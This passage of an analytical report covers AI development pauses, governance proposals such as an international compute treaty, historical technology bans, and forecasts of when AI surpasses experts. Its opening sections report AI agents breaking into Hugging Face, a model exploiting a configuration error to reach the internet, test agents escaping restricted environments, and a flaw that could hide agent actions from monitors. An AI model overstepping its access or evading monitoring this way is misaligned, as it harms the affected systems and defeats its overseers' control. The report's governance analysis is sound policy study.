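| OpenAI's first pause | August 2026 | Slowed one company for about two weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 2026 | Stopped its most advanced training for 11 days |
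| White House accord | September 2026 | Monitors, voluntarily |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | Shares information |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Slows one company by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*, the company suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

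The second pause began about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI then had teams of agents test its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

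These pauses show that a company can stop its most valuable work within days when it is worried enough. But OpenAI alone decided when to start again. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified the fixes. thezvi notes that a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already available by early December.

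Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Unlike that pause, its later delay was not a response to an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November, so that Anthropic could protect its model files better and improve alignment (making AI behave as people intend). The company was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by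 January.

Six weeks is a long delay in this industry, but it has little effect on the overall trend. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the company had made no progress for six weeks of a year and kept up that pace for the rest, it would still have improved them about 1.8 times as fast as before over the year. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

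### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

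A ban based on the petition's definition of superintelligence might not stop AI from surpassing the best human experts at every relevant task. The petition, as quoted by CBS News, defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Companies could therefore still legally build AI that beat the best experts only narrowly. In practice, regulators would probably have to set the limit well below superintelligence, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.

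The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was milder, as its title suggests. But in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Even if Congress passed it, the act could not directly stop developers in China.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

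His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The criticism was fair in September, but the training delay partly addresses it.

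Even so, Amodei doesn't want to prevent general superiority. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If his plan succeeds, AI will surpass the best experts slightly later and more safely.

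Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't build it safely. The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block the training of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards. If no company ever met the standard, regulators could use this last power to stop development beyond those levels, but only in countries that adopted the law.

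The most unusual proposal is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of 14 days. If each generation of models needs the help of the one before, the wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year, however fast the AI works:

| Wait | Most generations per year | Time for 49 generations |
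|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 years |
| 60 days | 6 | About 8 years |
| 90 days | 4 | About 12 years |

In the earlier example of AI that designs better AI, each generation is 10% better than the last, so a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. The legal version would therefore slow an intelligence explosion a great deal. But companies could respond by making each generation a bigger step, and ordinary progress would slow much less because each generation already takes months.

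thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to separate two questions that his wording merges. One is whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, and the other is whether they would join. The worry that authoritarian states will get there first applies only to a pause that leaves them out. Amodei's other reasons would apply even to a worldwide pause, but thezvi sees no explanation of why he thinks companies can build such AI safely. thezvi also doubts that outside evaluators are getting the full access Amodei promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. That matters for any future stop, since outsiders who can't see everything can't confirm that a company has stopped.

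### How governments responded

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. It had some reason to, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions would make a slowdown safer for the United States but give China less reason to join.

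On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't require anyone to train less.

The agreement with China commits the two governments to even less. They will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to the official statements compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release. They planned to discuss this further in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff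 the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. A reporting channel could still help with a later stop, because officials who already exchange technical information would have less to build.

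### A treaty that would stop development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for stopping. It comes from governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would keep using today's AI but stop making it much more capable.

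The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ calculations and allow runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ only under supervision. It would also ban using more than $10^{23}$ calculations to train an existing model further, since companies could otherwise keep improving the large models they already have. Training the largest models of 2025 probably took about 500 times the $10^{24}$ limit.

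To enforce this, governments would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. In practice, an H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations per second during training. The largest unregistered cluster would therefore need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

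or about five years, to reach the main limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in three days. Inspectors would therefore look mainly for large hidden clusters, while other monitors followed new chips from the factory to registered data centres.

Better algorithms are the hardest problem for the treaty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the treaty's computing limit would match the largest models of 2025 in less than six years. Governments could cut the limit to a third each year, but after ten years a single H100 chip would reach it in about 12 hours, and inspectors could not find every such chip. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would check compliance by keeping track of leading researchers, interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers.

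Thezvi reports that in late 2026 OpenAI suggested another measure of progress, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. The company published how the perplexity of its base models, measured before any reinforcement learning, had changed over time. A limit based on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improved. But it would miss whatever models gain from reinforcement learning, and a company would have to train a model before anyone could measure its perplexity.

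### Enforcement, rivalry and lost benefits

Under MIRI's treaty, members could respond to a violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, by destroying data centres. This might deter a small country. The threat is much less credible between the United States and China, because either would risk nuclear war by attacking the other.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that the two wouldn't need to attack each other. If one side cheated, the other could resume its own development, so cheating would restart the race rather than guarantee a victory. This deterrent works only if a government can detect a violation before the cheater gets far ahead. A year's delay in detection may not matter if the cheater needs five years to build superior AI, but if it needs only one, it could finish before the other side responds. A stop is therefore harder to enforce the closer AI is to general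 superiority when the stop begins.

Rivalry is the deeper problem, but its strength depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a government is sure it would win the race. Winning is worth $V$ to it if its AI stays under control, losing control costs $L$, and the chance of losing control is $p$. Racing then looks better than a joint stop only if

$$(1-p)V > pL \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

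If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning the race would be good, a government should prefer to stop once it puts the chance of losing control above about 9%. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News. A leader who agreed with him might refuse to race even if a rival had already stopped, while one who put the danger at one in a thousand would race. New evidence about the danger could therefore matter more to a treaty than better inspections.

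The strongest argument against a permanent stop is that people would lose the benefits of advanced AI. In his first essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to six million preventable deaths. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million people alive today on average, almost as many as would die from 14 years of delay. By this rough measure, which ignores future generations, a delay of a decade or two is easy to justify if it makes AI noticeably safer, but a permanent stop is not, unless the risk would otherwise remain high.

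Scher and colleagues would partly agree, since they want to prevent *premature* superintelligence and their treaty would hold only until people could develop it safely. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a similar condition for lifting its proposed ban. So if the best-known campaigns for a ban succeeded, they would mostly delay general superiority. The delay would become permanent only if researchers never convinced the public that such AI was safe.

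Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically feasible if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that there isn't yet enough political will to do so.

### Technologies that people held back

People have given up useful technologies before, sometimes without a disaster to prompt them. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby in the 30 years since Dolly's birth, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But a cloned child offers no military or economic advantage, and few people want one. Dolly was also the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and no doctor could justify that failure rate with human mothers.

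Scientists do not always obey rules like the ban on cloning. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite wide agreement that it was too early to try. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the girls had been born.

Nuclear power shows that a country can give up a technology with large economic benefits. In 1978, before any of the famous reactor accidents, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. Italy voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, as it had decided to do after the Fukushima accident. These countries could replace the electricity with coal, gas, renewables or imports. Meanwhile France kept its reactors and China built dozens of new ones, so the technology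 kept developing. Likewise, no country can prevent general superiority on its own, because others can keep developing AI.

Weapons are a closer comparison, because a country that gives them up worries about rivals that don't:

| Technology | What happened | Gain from breaking the rule | How easily others can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | No confirmed birth | Small | With difficulty |
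| Nuclear power | Some countries stopped, others expanded | Moderate, as there are substitutes | Easily |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban | Large, in Soviet eyes | With great difficulty |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Large | Fairly easily |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Almost entirely phased out | Small, as there are substitutes | Fairly easily |

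The Soviet Union helped draw up the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals is the encouraging case. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that someone was producing CFC-11, a banned chemical. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years. This worked both because the violation was detected and because factories had affordable alternatives, so China gave up little by enforcing the ban.

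Nuclear weapons fall in between. The United States couldn't keep them to itself for more than four years. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, and there are still only nine. Inspections helped because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants. American promises to defend allies that didn't build their own weapons also helped. These efforts limited how many countries got the bomb, but a ban on general superiority would have to stop even the first country or company from reaching it.

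The size of the gain from cheating seems to have mattered most, followed by how easily others could detect it. With AI the gain would be large, because AI could bring both wealth and military power, and there is no obvious substitute for AI that surpasses every expert. Detection is currently more like detecting nuclear weapons programmes than biological ones, because the largest training runs need huge data centres. Better algorithms would gradually make violations harder to detect, as with biological weapons, which can be developed in an ordinary building.

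## When do forecasters expect it?

Forecasts from 2026 for AI that rivals or surpasses human experts run from 2027 to about 2050, and a large survey of AI researchers in 2023 produced one date as late as 2116. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree, mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development, and partly because they were predicting different events under different assumptions. Several of the best-known dates hold only if no disaster disrupts science, or if nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they can't be used to judge whether a war or a ban will prevent general superiority.

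### Surveys of AI researchers

Polls about human-level AI go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take. The most common answer was more than 50. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

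Müller and Bostrom, who collected these polls, ran their own in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses to 549 invitations. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. People who had attended conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the responses, which probably made the median dates earlier. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

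Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 75% overall but 50% among the most-cited authors. Multiplying that 50% by the same group's 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 gives about a 25% chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and such machines follow within 30 years. A much smaller poll in 2009 was about Nobel-level research, which is closer to the standard of the best experts. The 21 respondents, all attendees of an AGI conference, gave AI a 50% chance of doing such research by 2045.

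*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2016, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. It defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. This gap is hard to explain by differences in the evidence about AI available on the two continents. Forecasts did not clearly differ with respondents' citation counts or time in the field.

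Grace and a larger team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers took part and the 50% date for HLMI was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds.

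### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey also had a question on "full automation of labor", for which the 50% date was 2116. The 2016 survey showed a similar gap, with 45 years for HLMI and 122 for full automation.

The two dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation that way too. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI.

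Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But under the 2016 wording, full automation arrives when "machines could be built" that do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anybody builds them. Some respondents may have imagined deployment anyway, which could explain the gap, since hospitals and courts might take decades to adopt machines that already work.

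Differences in how the questions were set up probably explain more. Different respondents answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves. Those asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016, North American respondents thought it would take 124 years before machines could do an AI researcher's job, 50 years longer than respondents from the same region expected for *every* task. Someone who has just thought about a difficult job in detail may notice obstacles they would overlook if asked only about "every task".

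The 2023 questions also differed in that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the 69-year gap. If a disruption had a 2% chance of happening each year and set progress back ten years, it would delay HLMI by about five years on average over the 24 years to 2047.

Neither date is a direct estimate for general superiority, because both questions include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. The question about occupations may be the better guide in one respect. General superiority depends on the hardest relevant task, and people who have just gone through a list of jobs are more likely to have a hard one in mind. But the group doesn't have a settled view if its answer moves by 69 years with the wording. Even asking "by what year is there a 50% chance?" instead of "what is the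 chance by this year?" shifted the answers by ten to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### A panel and a crowd

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Few surveys use a definition closer to general superiority, though the best expert in a field may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile.

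The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Without the "if", the chance by 2050 is roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

so the experts' overall median lies somewhat later than 2050. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products.

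On Metaculus, anyone can predict when AI will pass a set of tests. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on its list of AGI questions was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The tests for the weaker version include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A system could pass either set without approaching the best human experts. Because assembling the car is a physical task, a system could also fail the stronger set despite surpassing those experts at every intellectual task.

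Both sets of forecasts are also old for such a fast-moving subject. They predate the surge of mathematical results that AI produced in October and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

That finding had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues there wrote that all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

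The group's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In November 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said AGI would probably come around 2030. By August 2026 he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, still the earliest forecast in the group. Three months later, even his more cautious colleagues expected one in 2027.

METR's report moved them so much because it contradicted their own model. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of projecting from the new evidence:

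| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filter the group's main model for simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
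| Extend employees' estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The five methods agree to within about a year and a half, but their agreement is less convincing than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most of them draw on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work, so a mistake in either source would change several of the dates at once.

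The February date is especially fragile. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speed-up and looked at when the superhuman researcher appeared in the rest. But the model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, and the few remaining futures may be unusual in other ways too. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

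The measurement could also be inaccurate. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. With AI's share at about 80%, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the low end, progress would be much closer to what the group's old model predicted.

*AI #194*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter from two days later, argues that forecasters changed their minds too much, even if some were making up for having changed them too little before. thezvi thinks METR's result was roughly what existing trends and comments from the companies' employees had suggested. If so, the report should have made people more confident in their existing views without moving anyone's date by more than a year.

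A superhuman AI researcher might still be bad at diplomacy, so Lifland and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%. Theirs is the most detailed forecast of almost exactly the event this report considers, differing only in that it covers "virtually all" tasks rather than every relevant intellectual task.

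### Christiano, Erdil and other researchers

Paul Christiano heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment research at OpenAI and safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said there is "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" on the current trajectory and "if we do not slow". He was referring to systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling.

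Even with AI development at full speed, he gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving by November 2027. That is an alarming chance of something so drastic, but he still thinks it more likely than not that superintelligence won't arrive by then.

He had changed his mind because of two developments in the previous two months, according to quotations in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These were how well AI performed at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from METR and Anthropic about the pace of progress. He also said his most obvious past mistake had been to expect slower progress.

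Christiano described what would happen without any acceleration in one of his Hinton Lectures, a series of talks on AI safety in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that if progress since 2018 is a guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. The two statements are compatible because, if four years of progress at the old pace would be enough, a sharp acceleration could produce the same progress in one year.

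Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any computer game on Steam, a large online shop.

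These differences are smaller than the dates suggest. Someone who gives a 20% chance and someone who gives a 55% chance expect different outcomes, but neither can be confident of being right. Patel reports that both men think society should be preparing for such AI now.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, thought in June that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Patel predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. His prediction is close to the definition of general superiority, but it only requires AI to equal the best experts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says he has argued for a year and a half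 that poor learning abilities limit what current models can do at work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will speed up the research that could fix this.

### What company leaders predict

The heads of AI companies tend to give early dates. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote on X that AI should be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Relevant intellectual tasks are mostly digital, so this comes close to predicting that AI will surpass the best human experts at all of them within about a year. NDTV Profit reported no argument from Musk for the date.

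In a February interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and thought it might be only a few years away, or even arrive in 2026. The phrase comes from a 2024 essay in which he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* remarks that Anthropic's spending didn't fully reflect Amodei's optimism. thezvi also gives an innocent explanation: a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys computing power for growth that comes slightly late. Even so, the spending suggests that Amodei wasn't willing to risk the company's survival on the earliest dates.

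These leaders know about unreleased models, which makes their forecasts worth hearing. They also have a lot of money at stake. Investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most intellectual work, and talented researchers would rather join one. The forecasts may still be sincere. People who expected AI to take 50 years were less likely to found AI companies, so the founders would be an optimistic group even if all of them were honest.

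Some employees of AI companies predict slower change. NDTV Profit reports that Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, thinks that in the next 10 to 20 years AI could take over the remaining work that humans do.

The independent forecasters have interests too. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and so does Christiano, at least until companies can protect their models from theft. An early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stresses that he speaks only for himself. His forecast leads him to call for slower development, which does little to make OpenAI look good.

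### Which event, and on what condition

Placed side by side, the main forecasts turn out to have few events in common.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 | No major negative disruption of science |
| Survey by Grace's team, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | No major negative disruption of science |
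| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
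| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers don't slow down |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None |
| Patel, 2026 | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None |
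| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years | None |
| Musk, 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | By the end of 2027 | None |

None of the large surveys asked about the best experts in every field. They asked about typical workers, or about tasks that include physical work such as laying bricks. The forecasts that come close to this event draw on a narrower group than the surveys did. They are the judgements of a few individuals, most of whom follow AI for a living and know one another's arguments.

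It isn't obvious which way this biases the surveys. Beating the best surgeon's diagnosis is harder than beating a typical surgeon's, so general superiority could come later than HLMI. But HLMI in the 2023 survey also requires good, cheap robots, so it could come later than general superiority. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons to expect a long delay between matching people and surpassing the best of them. It argues that human training data makes it easier for AI to improve within the human range than to go beyond it, and that genius requires perfecting a large bundle of skills. If so, an AI with a few extraordinary strengths could beat experts in particular contests well before it was better than them at their work as a whole.

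### What the conditions leave out

Like Müller and Bostrom, Grace's team told respondents to the 2023 HLMI question to assume no major disruption of science. The team kept its main questions largely unchanged, so the HLMI dates from 2016 presumably depend on that assumption too. The assumption clearly excludes a nuclear war, but it may not exclude a collapse in AI funding, which would not disrupt the rest of science, or an international ban on training large models. Respondents may have interpreted it differently, so nobody can say exactly which obstacles their dates take into account.

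One survey result bears on whether only a dislocating event could prevent such AI. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of giving a year. Of the 170 respondents, seven said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. So about one in six saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never arrive, even if science continued undisturbed. General superiority is a higher standard than matching typical workers in most professions, so the same people would probably have been at least as doubtful about it. Müller and Bostrom excluded the "never" answers when they calculated the dates.

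The newer forecasts have a different gap. Lifland and colleagues exclude only a deliberate slowdown, so in principle they allow for war. Allowing for war makes little difference over a single year, since the yearly risk of such a major disruption is low. But a slowdown is the obstacle that could matter most by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 50% lowers the overall chance from about 56% to about 38%, with no change in the technology.

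Forecasts also affect the chance of a slowdown. If enough politicians and executives came to believe that AI would surpass every expert within a year, some of them would try harder to prevent it. Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, hope for this reaction. If it delays a superhuman AI researcher past 2027, the missed date won't show that their forecast was wrong.

OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more are presumably too short to count as "substantial" slowdowns, but a six-month delay might. Unless forecasters say in advance how long a slowdown has to be, they can blame almost any missed date on one.

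Metaculus needs no such rule because its questions depend on what actually happens, so its forecasters have to allow for wars, bans and bankruptcies. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 has a different condition. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2100 but allows for setbacks before then. The 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI by 2100 covers permanent obstacles, while temporary ones can make the median year later. Those two figures are probably the most informative in the table about obstacles, though neither shows how much of the doubt is about war and how much is about the technology.

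### How the same evidence gives 2027 and 2050

Differences in definitions and conditions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different dates. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, disagree even though both know METR's results and discussed roughly the same event.

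Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips ever more efficiently to improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. If this continued for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

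A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $N$ be the amount of progress still needed for general superiority, measured in years at the old pace. Suppose that progress at the start of 2027 is twice as fast as the old pace, in line with METR's estimate, and that the pace then doubles every six months. After $t$ years, the total progress is

$$\int_0^t 2 \cdot 4^u \, du = \frac{4^t - 1}{\ln 2}$$

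years' worth at the old pace. Setting this equal to $N$ gives the arrival date. The table compares Christiano's four years with the 23 years that somebody would need to assume to get 2050.

| Pace from the start of 2027 | 4 years of progress needed | 23 years of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | Start of 2031 | Start of 2050 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | Start of 2029 | Mid-2038 |
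| Doubles every six months | December 2027 | January 2029 |

The two estimates of how much is left to do lead to dates 19 years apart at the old pace, but only about 13 months apart with the feedback loop. If the loop works, Kokotajlo doesn't need to know how far today's systems are from the best diplomats. That distance matters a great deal for someone like Erdil, who doubts the loop, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

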